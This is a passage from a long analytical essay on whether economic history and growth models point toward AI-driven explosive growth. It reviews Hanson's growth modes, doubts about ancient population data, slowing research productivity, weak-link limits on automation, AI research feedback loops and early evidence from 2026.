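The main forecast varies between versions. Hanson announced the first version in June 1998 in a message headed *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, possibly within about 50 years. The May 2000 version says the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The abstract of a later, more careful version, quoted on Pablo Stafforini's site, says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time Hanson puts in days rather than years.

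He made a simpler calculation in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), where the economy doubles every 15 years, past transitions sped up growth by 60 to 250 times, and the next doubling time is between a week and a month. The arithmetic is wrong, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. He also counted nine doublings during the hunting era, seven during farming and ten so far during industry, so the next transition was either overdue or, judging by brain growth, due by about 2075.

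### How well the forecast holds up

The forecast generalises from two past transitions to faster growth, or three if the growth of brains counts as an economic mode. Hanson included brains because a human-sized brain had to evolve before a human economy could grow, but he conceded that brain size doesn't translate very directly into output.

Hanson's range of one to two weeks is this narrow only because he chose one fit over another. Both fits use eight adjustable numbers, and their average errors were close, at 1.7% for the one he preferred and 1.8% for the sum of four curves. When he applied the same reasoning to the sum, he got doubling times for the next mode of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. A doubling time of four years means growth of 19% a year, which is just below Cotra's threshold for transformative AI. Whether the economy doubles in weeks or years in the next mode depends largely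 on whether the industrial revolution was one slow transition or two quick ones.

Three of the ten sample dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. None has passed since, and the next is 2032. Hanson himself noted that industry had already multiplied output by more than hunting or farming did, although by his definition it had not fully arrived. This could mean that a transition is overdue, as he suggested in 2008, but it could equally well mean that modes do not all add a similar amount of growth, in which case the dates have no basis.

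Hanson also tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with later growth. In DeLong's figures, GWP grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of four curves predicted 35-fold growth, while the fit Hanson preferred predicted 22-fold, mostly because it put the arrival of industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. He took this as a sign that the model's dates are less reliable than its growth rates.

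The years since then allow another test. The preferred fit implies that GWP should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the sum of four curves implies about 2.4-fold. In ordinary statistics, it doubled. These figures are not quite comparable, because DeLong's series allows for new kinds of goods and so grows perhaps 0.7 percentage points a year faster than ordinary estimates. A similar allowance brings the actual increase to about 2.3-fold, which is close to the sum of four curves and well short of the preferred fit. The preferred fit, which is the model behind the forecast of weeks, has therefore done worse in both tests.

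Neither fit explains why a new mode begins. Roodman points out that, taken literally, the formula implies that every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors 2 million years ago, but was too small to notice. In the sum of four curves, an industrial sector that doubled every 15 years throughout history would have been about 10<sup>38</sup> times smaller in 1 CE than in 1903, which is far less than one person's work.

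Hanson himself suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He also looked for something that grew at industrial speed before the economy did, and pointed to scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when GWP took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the industrial mode was a new way of creating and spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. This is a reasonable guess about the last transition, but it doesn't identify what would trigger the next one. By 2008 he thought the most likely trigger was machines that could replace human labour.

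### Guesswork in the ancient figures

Hanson and Roodman both need estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel examined these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and concluded that most are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for the period from 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

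Most of this literature depends on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer, DeLong and Hanson all used it, and Maddison relied on it extensively for the years before 1500. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) examined where the atlas's numbers came from. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, and nothing to base a calculation on for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures for both. Their estimates for Burma start in 400 BCE, although the data they had were a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

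Guinnane found signs that they had often picked a growth rate first and worked out the population from it. The atlas has population exactly doubling between 1 and 1000 CE in 35% of the countries with figures for both dates, and it gives Afghanistan half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900. Where better evidence exists, the atlas can be badly wrong about growth. It has the population of England and Wales rising by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, while a later reconstruction from records of births and deaths has it falling slightly.

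Errors in the figures for individual countries might partly cancel out in a world total. The more serious problem for forecasters is that McEvedy and Jones had expectations about how the total should change over time. They defended their figure for 1 CE by saying it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they believed population had followed. Guinnane also warns that they often inferred population from the kind of economy they thought a place had, so a researcher who uses their figures to study economic growth may just be recovering McEvedy and Jones's opinions. Agreement with other world totals is weak evidence that their figures are accurate, since they deliberately kept close to earlier estimates.

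Whether population growth appears to accelerate during the farming era depends heavily on the estimate for 1 CE, the date that divides the era into an earlier and a later period. The atlas gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500, so growth averaged 0.038% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second. If there were really about 230 million people in 1 CE, growth was about 0.04% a year in both periods, with no acceleration. This would be an error of about a third, and Maddison's own total for that year was close to 230 million.

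Garfinkel tested the same point statistically by using population figures up to 1700 to estimate the equivalent of Roodman's *B*, the strength with which growth responds to size. His range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. The pre-industrial data therefore don't show that growth was speeding up, but they don't rule out a moderate acceleration.

### Evidence from radiocarbon dates

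Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations without the atlas. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bones and seeds, so researchers can count the radiocarbon-dated remains from each century and use the count as a rough index of population. The studies Garfinkel collected often show a region's population surging within a particular millennium and growing slowly or not at all before and after. They usually linked the surge to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel saw this pattern as at least weak evidence against smooth hyperbolic growth.

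Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's argument in the comments. He wrote that the supposed turning point came at a different time in each region, and that farming of some kind had usually begun earlier. He also argued that if archaeologists identify "intensive" farming partly by the rise in population, intensive farming cannot also explain that rise. Garfinkel said he did not know whether they did. Christiano added that a smooth trend with random shocks also produces bursts and pauses, and that joining two unrelated curves will nearly always give a good-looking fit.

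The index may be misleading. Settled farmers leave different rubbish from people who move around, so the number of datable remains could change even if the population did not. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are close to useless for this question, and that the other ancient datasets probably are close to useless.

In a large radiocarbon study, *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly found that human populations grew by about 0.04% a year over most of the last 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than hunter-gatherers living at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's model, in which farming populations grow hundreds of times faster than hunting ones, or with a hyperbola, in which the growth rate rises with population. The result fits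 better with the idea that the end of the ice age let all populations grow faster, whether or not they farmed, although it depends on the same uncertain link between remains and population size.

### Stages or a noisy curve

If the ancient figures are this poor, the choice between stages and continuous acceleration depends heavily on which seemed more likely beforehand. Christiano agreed with Garfinkel that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use. But he thought discarding them weakens the case for both theories, since the slow growth of those centuries was also some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration.

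He argued that continuous acceleration is the better starting assumption. A model with three separate exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and any one version of it is less likely to be true before looking at the data. The data are best for growth since 1500, which clearly sped up over several centuries and looks nothing like a jump from one constant rate to another. He suspected that people take the three stages seriously mainly because they have heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and this tradition rests on the sort of guesswork Garfinkel wanted to discard.

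Garfinkel accepted part of this but thought that the differences between kinds of society should count as evidence too. Nomadic hunter-gatherers can't accumulate much equipment or livestock. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, had few educated people and did almost no organised research. It would not be surprising if each kind of society had its own maximum growth rate. He also pointed to modern countries that stagnated for decades under bad institutions and then grew rapidly once the obstacle was gone, a pattern that population size does not explain.

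Christiano granted this for farming, where there is a simple reason to expect a break. If people both find and grow food, and only the amount they grow is increasing, growth in total food will jump when they start to grow more than they find. For industry, he thought Garfinkel's list of differences was too long. Seven causes that vary independently would produce gradual change, so a break needs an explanation of why they all shifted together. Garfinkel replied that one may have set off the next. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the new industries then paid for more invention.

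Roodman also replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* is 1, as in Kremer's model. Any *B* above zero still leads to infinity at a finite date, so evidence against *B* = 1 is not evidence against a singularity. Garfinkel rightly accepted this point, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because data that can rule out 1 may be too rough to distinguish 0.3 from zero.

Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but complained that nobody had written down a compact theory of how one episode leads to the next. He also noticed that growth in stages can still reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose Hanson's next mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, each mode lasts for eight doublings, and each is 150 times faster than the one before. The first new mode would last 18 weeks and the second less than a day, and the entire infinite series would take about four months.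 Hanson didn't predict this because he expected physical limits to end the sequence.

### Was the industrial revolution a break?

The industrial revolution has by far the best records of any of the transitions, so it should be the easiest to classify. Historians once described it as a sudden take-off, but in the 1980s and early 1990s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated British output and found much slower growth. For the first three decades of the nineteenth century, they cut the estimate from about 3% a year to about 2%. They mainly argued that the famous inventions transformed a few industries, such as cotton and iron, while most people kept working in trades that had hardly changed.

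Later research found that Britain had more industrial workers in the mid-eighteenth century than Crafts and Harley had thought. Industry therefore added fewer workers during the revolution, and each worker's output must have risen faster than they had estimated. Crafts made this correction himself and concluded that their overall picture was still basically right. A further revision, *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023), found that productivity growth was very slow to pick up and did not peak until the third quarter of the nineteenth century, with a second peak a hundred years later. The essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* treats the debate between gradual change and take-off as settled in favour of gradual change.

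Slow growth in the national figures doesn't settle whether there was a break, though. If a new sector makes up 5% of an economy and grows by 10% a year while everything else grows by 1%, the total grows by only 1.45%. A new way of producing things can therefore look like a gentle acceleration for decades. Hanson's preferred fit includes this kind of gradual transition, with industry taking about four centuries to become dominant. The English productivity estimates by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson are harder to reconcile with a long smooth curve, because they show no growth for the three and a half centuries before 1600. But England is one country, and world growth can follow a hyperbola while individual regions stagnate.

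After 1492, maize and potatoes spread from the Americas to Europe, Asia and Africa, where they fed many more people. Garfinkel thinks this may account for much of the growth in world population between 1500 and 1800. If so, part of the growth that looks like a long run-up to the industrial revolution came from a one-off transfer of crops, and the underlying trend was flatter. But the transfer was arguably a result of better ships and therefore part of the trend.

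Growth within each stage could also be linear. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argues that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount occasionally changes over the long run. If productivity rises by 2 units a year, it grows by 2% when it is at 100 and by 1% when it reaches 200. Percentage growth therefore falls slowly within each stage until the yearly gain increases. Garfinkel mentions that historians commonly tell a similar story, in which growth slows within each era until a breakthrough revives it.

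### What each view predicts for this century

The competing descriptions of the past lead to very different forecasts:

| View of the past | Forecast for this century |
|---|---|
| Recent growth is the best guide | growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, so GWP doubles every 28 years or more |
| Productivity rises by fixed amounts (Philippon) | percentage growth in productivity drifts down unless the yearly amount changes |
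| The industrial revolution was a one-off (Garfinkel) | history gives little reason to expect another acceleration |
| Acceleration with a lot of noise (Christiano) | another acceleration is a serious possibility, with no particular date |
| A series of exponential modes (Hanson, May 2000) | a new mode is likely within a century and doubles GWP in weeks |
| A single hyperbola (Roodman) | growth becomes explosive, with a median date of 2047 |

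The number of past stages matters less for the forecast than whether more will follow. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that his case for taking explosive growth seriously would hold even if the hyperbola were wrong, because Hanson's stages also point to a dramatic acceleration this century. He concedes that we have no strong reason to expect the timing and size of new stages to follow a pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker without the hyperbola. Unlike Hanson's stages, the single break that Garfinkel sees three centuries ago doesn't point to another acceleration.

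Even people who expect a fourth stage can disagree about its speed by a factor of a hundred or more. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* uses the same three eras but gives only rough growth rates: less than a hundredth of a percent, a fraction of a percent, and single digits. It predicts sustained double-digit growth in the next era, with GWP doubling over a few years. The forecasts differ because they round the earlier speed-ups differently.

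Each year that GWP grows by about 3% is evidence against Roodman's hyperbola, which requires the growth rate to be rising already. It is much weaker evidence against a new stage, because a new growth mode has almost no effect on total output until it is large. In Hanson's 2008 scenario, the economy is doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. Such a forecast is hard to refute with growth statistics, which would also give very little warning if it were correct.

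## The slowdown since the 1960s and whether AI could reverse it

By Maddison's estimates, gross world product grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, faster than in any long period before or since. World population growth peaked in the same period, at 2.1% in 1968, and is now below 1%. Income per person in the richest countries had stopped accelerating long before then. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) shows that income per person in the United States has stayed close to a line rising by 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, apart from the Depression and the Second World War.

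Those years include electric light, the car, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet, and none of them changed the growth rate for long. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from falling. AI could then be the next such invention and hold growth at 2% for a while longer. He calls this a pessimistic view, but it fits the last century better than the hyperbola does.

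### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In Kremer's model, better technology produces more food, more food supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Davidson calls an input *accumulable* if higher output leads to more of it. Before about 1880, all the inputs to production (labour, capital and technology) were accumulable.

The *demographic transition* is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so population surges for a few decades until birth rates follow. In the most advanced economies, birth rates began to fall around 1880 even though incomes were rising. From then on, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. Poorer countries went through the transition later, so world population growth did not peak until the 1960s.

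More output still leads to more capital, but capital alone cannot keep growth accelerating. Davidson imagines handing out more and more good laptops around the world. At first people get more done, but eventually nobody is left to use the next laptop. He argues that this limit is why models like Roodman's predict faster growth than the richest countries have had since 1900.

A rival explanation is that new ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson checked this against several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas as hard to find as they have been. Once population stopped responding, the acceleration would have ended even if ideas had been much easier to find. These results favour the explanation based on birth rates, but they are only moderate evidence because economists built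 some of the models to reproduce this history.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Falling birth rates explain why growth stopped speeding up. They don't explain why it then stayed near 2% for more than a century while the number of researchers multiplied. Jones proposed an answer in 1995, with an equation for how research adds to technology:

yearly increase in technology = θ × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>φ</sup>

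*A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and if it is 0.5 they produce only 41% more. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if each discovery makes the next easier, and negative if people find the easy ideas first. Dividing by *A* turns the increase into a growth rate:

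growth rate of technology = θ × *R*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>1−φ</sup>

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets λ at 1 and φ at −2, which makes the last term *A*<sup>3</sup>. Each time technology doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research. For technology to keep growing by 1% a year, research has to grow by 3% a year.

Research has kept growing so far because the population grew and a rising share of people went into research. If research stopped growing when technology was improving by 1% a year, the rate would fall to 0.4% after 50 years and 0.25% after a century. Technology would then be 1.59 times as good as at the start of the century, compared with 2.7 times under steady 1% growth. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, and the share of people doing research cannot rise forever.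 Davidson therefore thinks growth will most likely decline unless AI prevents it.

The value of φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research produces. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by about 7% a year (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2020). Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had also fallen for crop yields and new drugs. For the United States as a whole, they calculated that it halves roughly every 13 years.

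Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to saying that ideas have become "harder" to find. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so it is unsurprising that it takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. Measured by the amount of density added, each researcher has become far more productive. Philippon's view that productivity rises by fixed amounts leads to the same complaint, that economists treat exponential growth as normal only because it is easy to write down. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem for the forecast, because Cotra defines transformative AI in terms of percentage growth, which has needed ever more researchers.

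### Have the great inventions already happened?

Robert Gordon makes a historical case for the same worry in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, arguing that many of the gains between 1870 and 1970 could happen only once. Running water and indoor toilets ended the daily carrying of water and waste. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet and then stopped getting faster. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, modern medicine and the telephone arrived within a few decades, and their effects took until about 1970 to spread through the economy. The computer revolution mainly changed entertainment, communication and information, and its boost to productivity had ended by about 2004.

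Gordon also expected an ageing population, rising inequality, stalled progress in education and government debt to slow the growth of ordinary incomes. He forecast that US output per hour would rise by 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. His account of what has already happened is strong, because improvements such as installing indoor plumbing can be made only once. His forecast is weaker because it assumes that no comparable inventions will follow, which cannot be established from a list of past ones.

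A different test is whether new research still changes the direction of its field. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tested this on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A paper scores close to 1, or highly disruptive, if later researchers cite it but not the older work it was based on, and close to −1 if they cite both together. Average scores fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science.

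Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the decline comes from gaps in the database. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because the database can't show whether later papers also cite the work it built on. Many of these papers do have references, and the gaps are more common among older papers. When Holst's team left those papers out, most of the decline disappeared. Park's team answered that the decline survives once they control for the problem. The size of the decline is therefore in doubt. Kelly and colleagues, using the wording of patents, also found a wave of breakthroughs after 1980. Bloom and colleagues' findings don't depend on citations, so they are a better basis for a forecast.

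### How AI could close the loop

Davidson asks what would happen if a company announced robots that could do any task a person can do, for less money. People could then use output to add more workers, as they once did, and more workers would produce more ideas. He argues that because growth accelerated the last time more output led to more workers, we should expect it to accelerate again.

A simplified economy shows how this works even when ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose machines do all the work, each machine's output depends on the level of technology, and the owners reinvest a fixed share of output in more machines and spend another fixed share on research. The number of machines grows by 5% a year. When technology has doubled, each machine produces twice as much, so the same share of output buys twice as many new machines per existing machine, and their number grows by 10%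 a year. With Jones and Tonetti's values for λ and φ, technology at first improves by about 1.7% a year, and growth then speeds up like this:

| Years from the start | Growth in machines | Growth in technology | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 10% | 3.3% | 13% |
| 45 | 20% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 60 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Research still has the diminishing returns represented by *A*<sup>3</sup> in Jones's equation, but the research budget now grows faster and faster along with output. Davidson gives this answer to people who say that diminishing returns rule out explosive growth. The example leaves out land, energy, wear and tear, and every task that machines cannot do. Ord showed that the infinity would also disappear if each round of research took some minimum time.

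The growth models that Davidson reviewed require AI to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including producing goods and services, doing research and putting new technology into use. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. In many of the models, machines must be able to replace workers easily enough that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large amount, could do any person's job. In their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise conclude that fully automating production would have dramatic effects even without automating research.

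### Davidson's odds and the objections

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100, meaning growth above 30% a year, at more than 10%. He estimated a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth, and multiplied the two. For the first number, he drew on estimates for 2080 that differ widely. AI researchers gave either about 30% or about 60% for full automation, depending on the wording of the question. Cotra's draft gave about 70% for human-level AI, and his own study of historical analogies gave about 15%.

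Those estimates date from 2021 or earlier, and AI has advanced very quickly since. Someone who now considers such AI almost certain this century, but leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged, would get a probability above one in three. The second number now matters more than the first, and better AI models provide less evidence about it.

Economists were far more doubtful. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert was 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. He points out that the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention AI. These omissions might explain some of their confidence, although economists presumably know that growth sped up during the industrial revolution.

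The objection that 30% growth is far outside anything seen before did not persuade Davidson, since growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 was also unprecedented. He took William Nordhaus's work more seriously. Nordhaus searched economic data for early signs of explosive growth and mostly found none, which Davidson accepted as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about 20 years.

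His harder problem was that something else might hold growth back, such as regulation, mining, slow physical experiments or people's ability to adjust. He thought this was less likely than not to prevent 30% growth, because the rewards for removing such obstacles would be huge and it could be enough for a single country to remove them. He also noted that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. But China was mostly adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast an economy can grow when it has to invent the technology first. Davidson admitted that he had spent very little time on this question. One of his reviewers, Anton Korinek, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow at 30% while the human economy it deals with does not.

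### When slow tasks hold back the rest

Much of the newer research is about these obstacles. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Economists call a part like this a *weak link*, because its failure can ruin the whole product however good the other parts are. If production needs every task, doing some of them extremely well adds little to total output.

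Computing is the best historical evidence for this. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's comparison that an ordinary desktop is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of about fifty years ago, yet nobody's productivity has risen nearly that much. Jones also shows that information technology's share of US income has been only about 3% to 4.5% since 1985. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

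Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula. Suppose AI makes a set of tasks completely free and unlimited, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of all costs. If the output of every other task stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Here σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 1 or above, unlimited amounts of one task mean unlimited output. Below 1, every task is essential. The results depend heavily on σ:

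| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of costs) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of costs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

A gain of 19% from doing all the world's thinking for free is strikingly small, partly because the calculation keeps the other tasks fixed and so leaves out most of the later effects. In practice, people who lost their desk jobs could become nurses, builders or electricians, and the unlimited thinking would presumably produce better tools for those jobs.

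Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate how automation would spread over time. Automation raises output, which pays for more ideas, and those ideas improve the machines until they can take over further tasks. In the first version, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives a slightly faster version of the second case, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040.

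The simulations start in 2020, and in the fast one the economy is already growing at over 4% per person that year, which did not happen. If the whole economy started to behave like the computer industry today, the same path would reach infinity in the mid-2060s.

The slow version is also closer to an explosion than its modest numbers suggest. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of all the feedback in one number, Φ. If Φ is below 1 and population grows at the rate *n*, income per person eventually grows at

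long-run growth = Φ × *n* ÷ (1 − Φ)

With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.5 gives 1% growth, 0.9 gives 9% and 0.95 gives 19%. Above 1, there is no steady rate and growth explodes. They estimate Φ at 0.95 for the slow version and 2.06 for the fast one. The slow version therefore approaches 19% growth, but takes more than a century to get there.

Φ depends on how fast people automated tasks in the past, and nobody has good records of that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 0.95 figure is therefore too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1.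 Weak links still slow growth in both versions, and that result is more robust than any of the dates.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice Jones's fastest figure, because it expects automation to come earlier than he assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute it more to AI researchers expecting machines that match people at almost any intellectual task, which most economists do not expect. Both explanations seem to apply, but to different economists. The lowest forecasts, such as Daron Acemoglu's of less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, assume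 fairly limited AI. Jones gets slow growth for decades even without that assumption.

### Feedback within AI research

Explosive growth might begin in a few industries before it reaches the rest of the economy. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test for whether this could happen in software. Once AI does all AI research, better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Under this test, the loop speeds up if the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the amount of research that went into it, and dies away otherwise.

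By the same test, chips are promising despite their falling research productivity. Transistor density grew by about 40% a year while research effort grew by only about 7%. If AI researchers ran on those chips and their number rose in step with density, research effort would grow much faster than the 7% needed. But with Jones and Tonetti's numbers for the economy as a whole, research has to grow three times as fast as technology, so better technology cannot sustain the loop unless some output is also spent on more machines.

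Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* divides the process into three loops and gives rough odds that each could keep progress accelerating by itself:

| What AI improves | Odds that this is enough |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production, meaning more chips of any design | about 80% |

Building more chips is the most likely way to produce a takeoff because it depends least on finding new ideas, but factories take years to build. Software improves fastest but is the least likely to produce one.

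*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in a model where research in one industry raises the productivity of research in others. For example, better chips help software research, and better software helps chip design. Higher output also pays for more research in every industry. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

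This result is much more dramatic than Jones and Tonetti's, although both start from versions of the same equation for ideas. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, and software has been improving far faster than technology in general. Davidson and colleagues find that weak links do not overturn the result if automation spreads fast enough, but Jones doubts that it will. Six years is also very short for a process that includes building chip factories, and Ord's minimum loop times would matter long before the simulation reached infinity.

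Another doubt is that the historical evidence about λ comes from periods when research grew by a few percent a year, while automation might multiply the number of researchers by a thousand almost at once. Epoch AI argues that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay an explosion. For example, a thousand AI researchers cannot run an experiment this month if its design depends on next month's results.

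### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Software should be one of the first fields to show whether AI removes weak links or leaves more work waiting behind them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding conversational assistants brought the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

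The gain was smaller at the stages closer to users. Demirer and colleagues found 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but people did not use apps any more than before. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, even lower than Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

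This limit could be tight. If coding and all the other steps combine with an elasticity of 0.25, and 180% more coding gives 30% more releases, then by a rough calculation unlimited coding would give only about 33% more in total. Larger gains would have to come from AI that also decides what to build, reviews the code, tests it and deals with customers. But coding agents are new and firms may reorganise around them, so the elasticity could be higher in ten years than current measurements suggest.

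Mathematics has far fewer weak links. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026), so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. Later that month, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models had found, without human help, the core of an algorithm that refutes a central assumption of computer science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

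These results are strong evidence for one part of the loop, the step from computing power to new ideas. In 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that machines could do original research at all. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. Testing a new battery or drug in the physical world takes months or years, however quickly someone thought of it. Very few theorems raise economic output soon after somebody proves them, so the proofs show little about the next step, from ideas to a larger economy that can pay for more AI.

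AI research falls between the two, since its experiments run on computers but need a lot of them. The evaluator METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that one measure of progress at OpenAI has sped up sharply this year. That finding is more directly relevant to the loop than a theorem is.

The evidence is weakest on the step from ideas to output. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. It was well above the 1.2% that Gordon forecast and above the average for 1970 to 2014, but below the US rate of 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970. A single year's growth is affected by the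 business cycle, so AI may have contributed little to it.

The figure counts against any claim that AI has already automated a large part of the economy. It helps much less in choosing between forecasts for later years. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, growth in 2026 would be barely above its old rate. The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues starts only when software research is fully automated, and the national figures might look ordinary until then. The gap between code written and software released could be an earlier sign. If AI started to take over the steps between coding and release that people still do, releases should begin to catch up with coding well before output per hour grew unusually fast.

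## Sudden jumps in technical performance

If AI transformed the economy quickly, measures of its capabilities would probably change before national output did. Some forecasters have therefore asked how often technologies have suddenly improved far beyond their past performance. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, spent several years collecting such cases, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises its findings.

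### Measuring a jump in years

A *discontinuity* is a single advance that puts a measure of performance many years ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains the calculation with an imaginary measure that had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula:

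size of the jump = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the last record

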